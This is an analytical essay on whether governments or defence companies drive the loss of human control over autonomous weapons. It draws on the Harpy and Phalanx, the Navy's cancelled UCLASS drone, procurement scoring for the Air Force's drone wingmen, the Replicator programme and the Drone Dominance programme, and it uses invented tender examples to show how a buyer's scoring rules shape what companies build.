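Israel's Harpy met a different need. Radar-guided missiles had shot down many Israeli aircraft in the 1973 war, and air forces wanted to destroy the radars without risking pilots. Before launch, a crew programs the Harpy with a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The drone circles the area until it detects a matching signal, then dives into the radar emitting it. The Israeli state owns the Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries.

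Cruder weapons left people out of the final decision long ago. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, points out that a land mine cannot tell friend from foe once troops have laid it. Steckler adds that American weapons have also had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance for decades. He thinks the biggest changes today are in scale and cost, citing a Ukrainian company that sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone.

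This history shows that governments wanted autonomous weapons before venture capitalists took an interest in them, but not that commercial competition was irrelevant. A private contractor, General Dynamics, developed Phalanx, and Israel exported the Harpy, including to China in the 1990s. Both weapons also attack a narrow class of objects, missiles and aircraft for Phalanx and radars for the Harpy. Software that targets vehicles or people near civilians has a much harder task, and the old reasons for removing a person from the decision don't automatically apply to it.

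### China

American officials often cite the size of China's forces. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy, the largest in the world by that measure. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation* quotes General Charles Q. Brown Jr., who warned in 2020, as Air Force chief of staff, of Chinese "aggressive efforts to negate long-enduring U.S. warfighting advantages." *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) attributes the urgency behind Replicator to China's rapid military advance.

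China also leads in drone manufacturing. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up over 80% of the world's commercial market and 90% of America's, and that American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. That advantage gives the American government a reason to want cheap drones whether or not anyone lobbies for them.

More drones need not mean less human control, since an army can train more pilots. Ukraine trained over 50,000 in 2025, according to Steckler. The argument that China's drone numbers will weaken human control also depends on the claim that China will let its weapons attack without waiting for a person and that any force that does wait will lose.

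Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who helped lead the US Army's Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace human decision-makers. He described a weapon that would fire automatically when its sensor detected movement. He named no Chinese weapon or order, so his statement is better evidence of what some American officers believe than of Chinese policy.

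China's public position is more cautious, though the ban it proposed at United Nations talks in 2022 is narrow. The ban would cover "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China described as lethal weapons that operate without human control for an entire task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. A weapon that a commander could recall would arguably fall outside the ban. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

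Diplomatic statements don't show what Chinese commanders tell their crews, and they don't support a confident claim that China has decided to remove people from decisions to kill. But fear that it has could change American rules even if the fear is wrong, because officials who expect a faster enemy will prepare for one. China's planners may be making the same guess about the United States, in which case each government would be reducing human control in response to the other.

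### When the armed services said no

The US Navy still has no stealthy attack drone on its carriers, which suggests that companies can't easily push militaries towards autonomy. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on a demonstration programme, according to *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (Gertler, 2015). Northrop Grumman built the aircraft, the X-47B, which landed on a carrier without a pilot in July 2013. The Navy planned to follow it with the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike aircraft, or UCLASS.

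In June 2011 the Pentagon's requirements council approved an aircraft that could survive in defended airspace, watch for long periods and make precision strikes. Eighteen months later the council made affordability the top priority and favoured surveillance where enemy defences were weak. The strike payload fell from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000, according to Turner and Wickert. The Navy said it could add more later. Critics replied that the endurance it wanted would force compromises in stealth and weapons that later upgrades could not undo.

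Four companies were ready to compete for the contract, and USNI News' *Some in Industry Concerned with Shift in UCLASS Requirements* reported that some potential builders were worried about the change. Congress favoured the more ambitious aircraft. For 2016 it authorised more than double the Navy's request and told the Navy to develop a drone that could penetrate enemy defences. In February 2016 the Pentagon cancelled UCLASS anyway and replaced it with an unmanned tanker to refuel piloted jets. The budget that made this change also funded more piloted F/A-18 fighters. Northrop Grumman later withdrew from the tanker competition, which Boeing won.

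Turner and Wickert blame bureaucratic resistance. They argue that the technology worked and Congress was offering money, which left the Navy's attachment to piloted strike aircraft as the obstacle. They think Posen's theory fits the case best, because civilians were pressing a reluctant service to respond to China. But the civilians in Congress lost, which they attribute partly to a lack of influential mavericks inside the Navy. Civilians were also divided, since the office of the defense secretary sent Congress the budget that ended the programme.

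Gertler found a more ordinary reason in the official record. The council had set a $150 million cap on the cost of the aircraft needed to keep one patrol going. If a patrol needed two aircraft, as Turner and Wickert estimate, each could cost at most $75 million, much less than a piloted stealth fighter. According to Aerospace America, the Navy maintained that a tanker was the right choice given its budget and the state of unmanned technology. *We Won't Be Launching Sharks with Lasers on Their Foreheads* (2016), a post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, praised the decision as the work of "a focused and learning institution."

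Cost probably explains part of the retreat, and attachment to piloted aircraft may explain why the Navy chose to save money on this programme. Either way, four large companies wanted to sell a more autonomous aircraft and the Navy refused. But the Navy wasn't defending a person's right to approve each strike, because an officer could have approved a stealthy drone's targets too. UCLASS is therefore clearer evidence that a military can resist unmanned aircraft than that it will protect human control.

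The Navy has since returned to the idea. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, report that on August 31, 2026, the Navy asked companies about a carrier drone that could carry four weapons of up to 2,500 pounds each into heavily defended airspace. The drone would be autonomous enough to handle a mission from launch to recovery without constant supervision from a piloted aircraft. Newdick and Rogoway point to China's progress with a similar aircraft, the GJ-11. Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman already had contracts for early designs, so the reversal came after both a Chinese advance and more work by sellers.

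The Army was reluctant too. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who led its aviation centre, rejected calls for more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, writes that when the Army did pair drones with Apache helicopters, it chose the ageing Shadow, which couldn't launch quickly enough or fly in the same weather, and treated it mainly as an aid to helicopter pilots. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, reported that people also resisted AI because they feared losing their value to the organisation.

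Steckler uses interviews with officials, soldiers and companies to identify eight barriers that slow the military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as his main example. He then considers what would happen to these barriers in a total war with a power such as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
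| Military culture | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Resistance would fade after early setbacks |
| Bureaucracy | The Pentagon's process for approving requirements was so slow that it has been abolished | Decisions would speed up |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Most obstacles would fall quickly |
| Industry | American drone makers rely on Chinese parts | Shortages of important parts would persist |
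| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter flew in 2013 but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019 | Tests would be faster, though forces would still need minimum safety |
| Fitting drones into units | Crews need training, spare parts and clear airspace | Integration would remain difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots reported waiting from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Commanders would probably keep their authority in the near term |

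Steckler expects the threat of defeat to remove obstacles that years of reform have not, which favours the state-driven account. He points out that Ukraine's leaders resisted small attack drones at first but accepted them when troops at the front needed them. But his forecast for the United States is a judgement about a war that hasn't happened.

Only the last row directly concerns human control, and it supports a different conclusion from most of the others. Steckler doubts that military leaders will soon lose their authority to approve the use of force, although he thinks a much larger and faster war could change that. He also wants to keep some of the delay. He thinks carelessly handing decisions to machines would make wars easier to start and encourage rivals to hand over decisions too.

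Someone who thinks sellers drive the change can accept most of this history. If the services resisted drones in 2016 and want them now, something overcame the resistance, and start-ups were pressing for change in the same years that officials grew more worried about China. The resistance shows that companies couldn't easily get their way, but it doesn't show why the services changed their minds.

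### Who decides what counts as a threat

Governments also have to interpret a threat before it changes their policy. Counting ships can't settle whether war is likely by 2027 or whether autonomous drones would decide it. Those are matters of judgement, and companies offer such judgements along with their products, as Anduril does with its "China 27" slogan. Steckler gives two more examples. Eric Schmidt has compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons, and Palmer Luckey argues that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. Companies may therefore have helped shape the threats that official memos name.

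Gholz, whose earlier work favours the state-driven account, provides some of the best support for this reply. In *The Defense Innovation Machine*, he and Harvey Sapolsky argue that warnings about America falling behind China are too alarmist. No other country comes close to American spending on military research. The warnings come from what they call a "thriving threat assessment system" that keeps searching for dangers, and they help sustain that spending.

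Companies belong to that system, but so do armed services competing for budgets and officials whose job is to look for threats. Government offices can change how a military imagines war without a seller's help. In his review of *Contemporary Military Innovation*, Sapolsky recounts how Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, brought Soviet ideas about future war into American debates on doctrine. Soviet planners feared American precision weapons and, without prompting from American sellers, overestimated the United States by assuming it would soon achieve everything they could imagine.

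Sellers also pay for some of the research that officials read. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thanked four companies, Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case, for supporting a report on AI and defence policy. It requires donors to leave it in control of its conclusions, and it said the author alone was responsible for the analysis. The funding does not show that the companies changed what the report recommended.

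The reply is therefore well supported as a warning against taking official reasons at face value, but much less so as a claim that companies created the fear of China. China has the GJ-11 and drone factories regardless of what Anduril tells its customers. Predictions about when China might attack, or whether it would let machines decide whom to kill, are much harder to check, so sellers have the most room to influence them. The argument for reducing human control depends more on these predictions than on the number of Chinese ships.

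## The case that the buyer's rules decide what competition rewards

On this view, competition can push toward more or less human control, because companies competing for a military contract try to do well on whatever the buyer measures. If the buyer pays for speed and low cost, they will look for steps to remove, such as a person's approval. If the buyer pays for human control and tests for it, they have a reason to build clearer displays and better warnings.

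### Where the idea comes from

Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, makes most of this case in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). She argues that good training data and thorough testing cost money, and that companies will pay for them only if governments consistently value them. A buyer that looks mainly at cost, delivery dates and technical performance therefore puts careful firms at a disadvantage.

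She proposes that buyers turn the law of war into requirements they can verify and reject any bid that doesn't meet them. Bids that pass would earn extra marks for qualities such as robustness and explainability. She expects that if several large buyers did this, companies would build all their products to the same standard. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) likewise describes how the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond the military.

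In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) studied efforts to speed up military buying in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, and concluded that current reforms are "neither inherently aligned with nor opposed to" responsible military AI. Much depends on whether officials write testable requirements before they invite bids, because safeguards are hard to add later. Their study covers responsible AI in general, of which human control is only one part.

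The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made an older version of this argument in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), where he denies that nuclear missiles became more accurate simply because technology naturally improves. The US Navy's early submarine missiles needed only to threaten cities, while the Air Force wanted missiles that could destroy protected targets such as silos. Airlines bought related navigation equipment, but once it was accurate enough they cared more about reliability and cost. MacKenzie also found, in work on supercomputers quoted in *Books and Culture*, that powerful organisations "shaped the technology of supercomputing as well as being its primary market."

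But MacKenzie also credits engineers such as Charles Stark Draper, who worked hard to persuade the armed forces that very accurate guidance was possible and worth having.

### Races that cut safety

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a similar problem in the race to build powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. In the model, each team has some level of capability and gives up some speed for safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

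Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.4. A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 can win by cutting its safety to 0.2, for a score of 0.5, but it then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The stronger team can anticipate this, so it has a reason to cut its own safety first. Nobody in the model inspects the work before the winner takes the prize.

Later models add inspection. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a cost that careless ones avoid, and they move more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that customers find out a developer ignored safety and refuse its product, so it earns nothing.

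A hypothetical example shows how inspection can change which firm profits. Two firms split a market worth 100 each round in proportion to their speed, and safety costs each careful firm 10. If both are careful, each earns 50 and keeps 40. If one cuts corners and works 1.5 times as fast, it earns 60 and spends nothing on safety. If a firm that is caught earns nothing that round, cutting corners is more profitable on average only when the chance of being caught is below one in three, leaving aside any prize for finishing first.

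People may not respond to risk so neatly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe option. In exploratory analysis, they chose it more often after their rival had done so and tended to choose it more often when they were behind.

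A heavier penalty might therefore do little once a company sees a rival pulling ahead. But the players could always choose the unsafe option and still win. A buyer can refuse an unsafe product outright, and then a company doesn't have to match a rival's shortcuts to compete.

### An invented tender

In a hypothetical tender with invented numbers, an army marks each bid for a strike drone out of 100 for speed, price and human control. A cheaper drone gets a higher mark for price. Bid A requires a person to approve each strike. Bid B requires no approval, but a supervisor can stop an attack.

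| | Speed | Price | Control | Total with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | Total with weights of 20%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 50 | 60 | 90 | 62 | 76 |
| Bid B | 90 | 80 | 40 | 76 | 58 |

When control carries 20% of the weight, B wins by 76 to 62, and A's maker learns that its approval step lost it the contract. With the same companies and drones but a 60% weight on control, A wins by 76 to 58, and B's maker has a reason to add an approval step. If speed and price split the remaining weight equally, A wins only when control carries more than 37.5%.

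The army could also refuse any bid with a control mark below 70. This rules out B until its maker redesigns it. Suppose the redesign raises B's control mark to 70 and lowers its speed and price marks to 75 each. With the original weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, B now scores 74 and beats A again. The companies still compete on speed and price, but only with systems that score at least 70 on control.

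A minimum can also lead a careful company to offer less control. If A's maker lets its control mark fall from 90 to 70, A loses four points from its total, but it gains more than four if the change adds over ten marks for speed. To prevent this, the army has to keep rewarding control above the minimum, as Allenhöfer's extra marks would do if they were large enough.

### Why control is hard to score

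An army can measure a drone's speed and check its price before buying it, but human control is harder to assess because it depends on operators' training, time and workload, which can change after the sale. A well-trained operator watching two drones may catch a mistake that a tired beginner watching 20 would miss, even with the same software. A good trial result may be a poor guide a year later if the army has given each operator more drones.

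A company can also claim human control by adding an "approve" button, which costs almost nothing, and promising that a person approves each strike. To make that approval meaningful, it may have to fit better cameras, slow down attacks or tell the army to hire more operators, any of which could lower its marks for speed or price.

A buyer could test how well operators control a system by hiding false targets among real ones while several alerts arrive at once. If operators using one system reject 18 of 20 false targets and operators using another reject seven, the buyer has found a difference that sales brochures would not show. But the test is expensive because it needs crews like those who will fight and has to be repeated when the software changes.

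Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments need their own experts or trusted outside evaluators, because they can't simply accept a supplier's assurances. In November 2025, Britain began piloting such a service, the AI Model Arena, which compares AI models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. A model could do well on all four even if its operator had only three seconds to decide.

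Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract, so officials can review design choices and learn where a system is likely to fail. American lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction on testing, as Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025).

### The Air Force's drone wingmen

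The US Air Force is running a large contest of this kind for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. On June 17, 2026, it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build at least 150 of them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* (2026). The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000.

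The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) names six companies that can compete for the software work over six years: Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Shield AI, Collins Aerospace (part of the defence group RTX) and the two aircraft makers. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027.

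The programme's public position requires more than human supervision of lethal decisions. After one of Anduril's jets fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, the U.S. Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger says operators confirm a target is hostile and authorise the shot. Major Trent McMullen, who helps run the test flights, says his team makes the software request permission before each simulated shot.

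The announcement of the live-fire test also quotes General Dale White, who said such tests show that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". He may mean only that software handles the steps after a pilot has approved a shot. But White didn't explain how broad the parameters could be, and a pilot who sets them for one target has much more control than one who sets them for any hostile aircraft in an area.

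The Air Force doesn't appear to have ranked the companies on control. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said it chose the aircraft makers for their ability to meet its schedule, cost and performance demands, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026). For the three software awards, the Air Force cited "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". The detailed scoring isn't public, so the Air Force may have counted control as part of performance, or required every bidder to accept human approval. The disclosed criteria most resemble the invented tender with a minimum, in which companies compete on speed and price within a limit.

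The Air Force's rules for paying software companies could encourage either more or less human control. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback, and it will also consider combat performance. Pilots will probably complain if they can't tell what a drone is about to do, which rewards companies for clear displays. But they may also complain if constant requests for permission distract them.

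McMullen's team has begun to measure this problem. In one test, the team studied pilots' workload and awareness of the fight as an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two uncrewed aircraft. It then recommended ways to show pilots what the software is about to do. Such tests could eventually give the Air Force a way to score human control. Shield AI already advertises software for several aircraft "operating together under human supervision, reducing operator workload". That could describe a pilot who approves every shot or one who only watches.

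So far the programme modestly supports the conditional view. New and old companies have competed hard on schedule and cost, and the Air Force still promises that a person will decide on every shot. But that promise is easy to keep while the drones have not yet entered service or been used in a war.

### Who writes the scoring, and who can drop the minimum

A company can weaken human control without ever mentioning who approves a strike. In the invented tender, with speed and price weighted equally, A wins by 69 to 67 when control carries 40% of the weight. At 35%, B wins by about the same margin. A company can therefore change the result by persuading officials to care slightly more about speed.

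Companies do argue for speed. In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, representatives of Palantir and Anduril pointed out that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin warn that closer collaboration with suppliers could let industry shape military requirements unless governments use that collaboration to question whether they need a product at all. This is a serious objection because it means pressure from sellers could reduce human control even when the buyer makes every formal decision.

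The state-driven account suggests a different weakness. A government can set the rules when companies compete for its contracts, but it also competes with other governments, and no customer enforces a minimum standard in that competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. That warning concerns systems far more powerful than drones, but a government losing a war could reason the same way about a rule that slows its weapons.

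Goussac and Boulanin accept that some states may knowingly give up safeguards under acute pressure. Ukraine, which rewards its drone units with points for confirmed hits, has said it doesn't intend to regulate AI in its defence sector. In the United States, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing and other oversight. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) argues that this power turns a baseline into "a negotiable exception". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the wider American reliance on regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

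The drone wingmen show how a minimum for human control could disappear without a change in the law. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the human approval step, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted, so the Air Force could relax its promise without a change to the directive. Borger wrongly attributes the step to the directive. The CRS's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) suggests that Congress may consider relying more on autonomy, since future versions may react faster than their operators. If the drones began choosing their own targets, a waiver for urgent need could exempt them from the directive's senior reviews, though not the legal review, according to an earlier edition of the CRS primer.

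## Who started the American drone programmes: Replicator and its successors

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. The Pentagon has since followed it with much bigger programmes. Outsiders can trace Replicator's origin almost month by month because two of its creators have published a history.

Hicks and Sherman took part in the events they describe. Hicks oversaw Replicator until January 2025, and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, argued for its name. Hicks is now a private-sector board director and adviser. The Pentagon reviewed the text before publication. Both writers have reason to present Replicator as a success and as an idea that came from officials. Still, they give names, dates and the order of events, and they admit some mistakes.

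### A plan for reform before a plan for drones

In 2021 Hicks asked the Pentagon's chief technology officer to find out where new ideas got stuck. The resulting map showed several "valleys of death", stages at which a promising product can run out of money or official support before it reaches troops. In April 2022 Hicks met Space Force officers and companies in California, and at a roundtable there she realised that she was no longer hearing about new problems. Officials had known about these problems for years and hadn't fixed them.

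The companies' complaints clearly made an impression on Hicks, which gives the seller-driven account some support. But the problem she describes was the Pentagon's slow purchasing, and she had ordered the study of it a year earlier. Neither author mentions a company asking for weapons that need less human approval.

In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, suggested that the department's leaders back one big bet that could produce results soon. She hoped a quick success would make wider reform easier. She and Hicks called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing", and worked on it for several weeks before choosing a type of weapon.

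Several types of system would have served Replicator's purpose, but Hicks thought of uncrewed ones first because she had watched the armed services neglect them for years, including when the Navy lowered its requirements for UCLASS. Shanaberger then sounded out officials in each service, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin gave his support, before Hicks told her to build the plan around attritable drones.

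This sequence fits the state-driven account a little awkwardly. Hicks worried about China throughout, but she started with a purchasing problem that start-ups shared, then chose a weapon she could use to show how to solve it. An official who started with a purely military problem might have chosen something else.

In the same month as Shanaberger's suggestion, 13 investors and companies sent Austin the letter asking for, among other things, a fund to support proven technologies until they win a contract. It's unclear whether the letter had any influence. Hicks and Sherman don't mention it, and it may have had no effect, since both sides had been discussing the same problem for years.

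In July a report by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for faster adoption of technology and "bold leadership" from the top. Hicks phoned several of the report's authors. Her office was already working on the plan by then, so the board may have encouraged it but did not start it.

### What the Pacific command had asked for

The best evidence for the state-driven account is a request from Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead American forces in a war with China. According to Hicks and Sherman, the command had recently told Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how attritable drones could help it. It had also asked the Defense Innovation Unit (formerly DIUx), which buys from commercial companies, to meet a list of its needs faster, and such drones were at the top of that list.

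Hicks and Sherman do not give the date or wording of that request. If the command made it before June 2023, military demand for the drones preceded Hicks's plan. But a company might have shown the command its products before the request. The command could also have wanted many cheap drones without wanting them to choose their own targets.

China's manufacturing capacity was also a military reason to want autonomy. At a Brookings (2025) event on Replicator, a speaker said China could outproduce the United States and called autonomy "a way to make yourself bigger than you are". The speaker said the purpose was not "to replace human beings" but to spread forces out and help the people in them. These remarks are about troop numbers and leave open how much those troops would decide.

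The formal requirements came after the announcement. The combatant commands stated their needs, the services nominated weapons to meet them, and Hicks approved the first group in December 2023. These steps normally take one to two years because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's staff finished in about four months by doing much of the work in parallel. They would put a command, the Joint Staff and a service on one secure call to confirm a requirement together.

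Sellers can gain influence when officials settle a requirement and choose a product at the same time, because the officials may describe the need in terms of what is available. Hicks's charter for the work encouraged this. One of its conditions was that emerging commercial technology might help solve the military problem faster, which favoured products that were nearly ready, whatever their level of autonomy.

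Not all military leaders were enthusiastic. At the first meeting in September 2023, some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing anything, and one wanted a definition of "attritable" that wouldn't conflict with their service's other plans. Hicks had expected resistance, so she left the choice of drones out of the memo that circulated through the department, then announced it in public to prevent anyone from weakening it. This fits Barry Posen's theory well, because a civilian leader, helped by sympathetic insiders, forced change on reluctant services in response to a foreign threat.

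### What companies wanted, and what they got

The US government set out to create some of the competition among American drone makers. DJI, a Chinese company, had taken almost all of the commercial market for small drones. Hicks and Sherman write that they wanted to stimulate an American and allied industry that China had crowded out. They thought if the Pentagon paid to take prototypes into large-scale production, "an entire new sector could be born and sustained."

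If companies now compete to sell autonomy, they do so in a market that officials helped to build. At least at the start, officials acted before companies did, which is the reverse of the seller-driven account. Companies could still drive later decisions, because an industry created by a government can go on to lobby it.

The announcement surprised many sellers. One venture capitalist compared it to "a really, really strong sucker punch." Hicks hadn't accepted all of industry's complaints. A week before the launch, she told Hinote, a retired general who had led the Air Force's futures office, that crossing the "valley of death" between prototype and production should be hard. He remembered her saying, "The quality of the idea has to be tested" (C4ISRNet, 2023).

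Companies then pressed the Pentagon to say which weapons it would buy, at what price and with what money. Hicks withheld most of this to keep it from China. The secrecy was hard on start-ups that had to show their investors results. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted to announce more systems than the department finally did.

In December 2023 Hicks met executives in California for an off-the-record discussion, and at least three of them complained anonymously to Politico. Chris Brose of Anduril publicly told the critics to help or keep quiet. Sellers could therefore argue directly with the person in charge, but they didn't get everything they wanted. The arguments Hicks and Sherman recount were about money and publicity, not about who approves a strike.

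The way Hicks's staff worked gives more support to Elke Schwarz's argument about culture. They used what they called the "Amazon Method", in which a team drafts the press release before it develops the product. Doug Beck, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, had been an Apple executive. The Amazon Method is stronger evidence of commercial influence than a borrowed slogan because it affected how officials did their jobs. But it is a way of launching a product, and it would have worked equally well for a drone that a person steers all the way to its target.

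### What the money bought

Replicator's first phase cost about $1 billion over two years. It had no budget of its own in the first year, so officials took much of the money from programmes that were underspending. Congress publicly acknowledged only "more than $200,000,000" for that year, to avoid revealing which weapons the Pentagon was buying.

By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30. Three-quarters of the winners were not traditional defence contractors, and many had never had a Pentagon contract. This was a real opening for newcomers, though the number of awards doesn't show who got most of the money.

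The Pentagon named only some of the companies selected for Replicator. Hicks and Sherman identify one, AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600 attack drone. AeroVironment was already publicly traded, so the venture capital timetable that Schwarz describes doesn't explain its interest in Replicator.

Replicator aimed to field "multiple thousands" of systems by August 2025. A former military official at the Defense Innovation Unit said that troops had received hundreds by June of that year, with thousands more on contract. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 study, noted that the unit had reported being on track in August. Both statements could be true only if deliveries rose very quickly that summer or if being "on track" didn't require troops to have the systems already. Hicks and Sherman had left the Pentagon by then and don't know whether Replicator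 met its deadline. They think it may have reached the goal since.

Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* is much harsher but does not name its sources. It describes drones that had persistent technical faults, cost too much and took too long to build. It reports that many of the systems officials considered were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and that Replicator failed to buy software able to command large groups of different drones.

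Hicks and Sherman confirm parts of this. Some of the nominated systems still needed work, and Hicks sent several back for more development or analysis. In the summer of 2024, with nearly half the time gone, she approved a second group of purchases, which emphasised software for communications, command and cooperation between different drones.

The missing software matters for human control because it would let one person supervise many drones at once. If Defense One is right, Replicator had the least success with the product most likely to reduce human control. The programme may have changed how the Pentagon buys drones much more than how soldiers use them.

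Replicator's larger effect was probably on later budgets. In March 2024 Hicks said she hoped the services would invest heavily in autonomy once Replicator had lowered the barriers. The budget law of July 2025 included $500 million to prevent delays in delivering attritable autonomous weapons. Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion in the same law went towards the kinds of weapons Replicator first bought.

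The Pentagon also used the Replicator process to defend bases and troops against small drones. Austin chose this second problem in 2024 after attacks by Iran and its allies in the Middle East and drone flights over American bases, so the threat plainly came before the programme. The Pentagon announced the first purchase in January 2026. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against equipment, such as drones, from its senior reviews. A system that shoots down drones by itself can therefore enter service with less scrutiny than an attack drone that picks its own targets.

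### What Replicator changed in human control

Hicks and Sherman write at length about oversight of schedules, budgets and bureaucratic obstacles. A committee led by Hicks and Grady met every quarter, a lower committee met about once a month, and Hicks received weekly updates. Hicks and Sherman complain that many Pentagon offices can block a programme, but no office's approval is enough to make it succeed. They don't discuss who would choose targets, and they don't report whether any Replicator weapon needed or received senior review under Directive 3000.09.

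Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the reviews, so the Switchblade 600 probably didn't need one if soldiers flew it by hand until the final dive, as Just Security described. The second group of purchases is harder to judge. Software that helps drones share information about targets an operator has already selected could also be exempt, but the drones would need the reviews if they used it to find new targets and divide them up among themselves.

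The directive makes the vice chairman one of the reviewing officials and lets the deputy secretary waive the reviews in urgent cases. The two people trying hardest to speed up Replicator therefore also had power over the checks on it. That doesn't show that they skipped any reviews, which they may have held quickly and properly because the necessary offices were already involved. Only the records of reviews and waivers could show what happened.

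In November 2023 the Associated Press published *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak 2023). Replicator did speed up decisions about what to buy, but Hicks and Sherman describe no decision to let a weapon attack without a person's approval. The first phase ended before President Trump ordered the directive rewritten in June 2026. Bajak's prediction may still prove right about Replicator's successors, which have far more money.

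### Drone Dominance

Trump signed an order on "drone dominance" in June 2025. The budget law of early July set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on them days later. The resulting Drone Dominance programme focuses on drones under 20 pounds, especially "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

Senator Roger Wicker explained the reasons at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026 (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). He said that Ukraine had shown how important such drones were and that China had used subsidies to capture more than 90% of the world's non-military market. American drones cost between 5 and 25 times as much as Chinese ones. Wicker expected the programme to deliver 300,000 drones by the following year. Its $1.1 billion budget would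 allow about $3,700 per drone.

These purchases show that an army can buy huge numbers of drones and still keep a person in direct control of each one. Under the state-driven account, Ukraine and China explain well why so many drones are being bought, but not how much of the flying the software will do. That depends more on how officials choose the winners.

Travis Metz, who ran the programme at the time, told the senators he had long experience as a venture capitalist and wanted to bring a "commercial mindset" to it. In the first round, 25 companies brought their drones to Fort Benning in Georgia, where military operators tested them. The winners were to share orders for 30,000 attack drones. Three more rounds would follow at six-month intervals, with larger orders, lower prices and harder missions.

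Metz said the operators would score drones on "ease of use and lethality". Either criterion could reward more autonomy. A drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts the radio link will hit more targets, and a soldier may find a drone easier to use if the software does more of the flying. But ease of use could also reward a clear picture and simple controls, which help a pilot see a mistake and break off. The effect on human control depends on what the test missions include. If every target is an enemy vehicle in an empty field, companies gain nothing by helping pilots recognise civilians.

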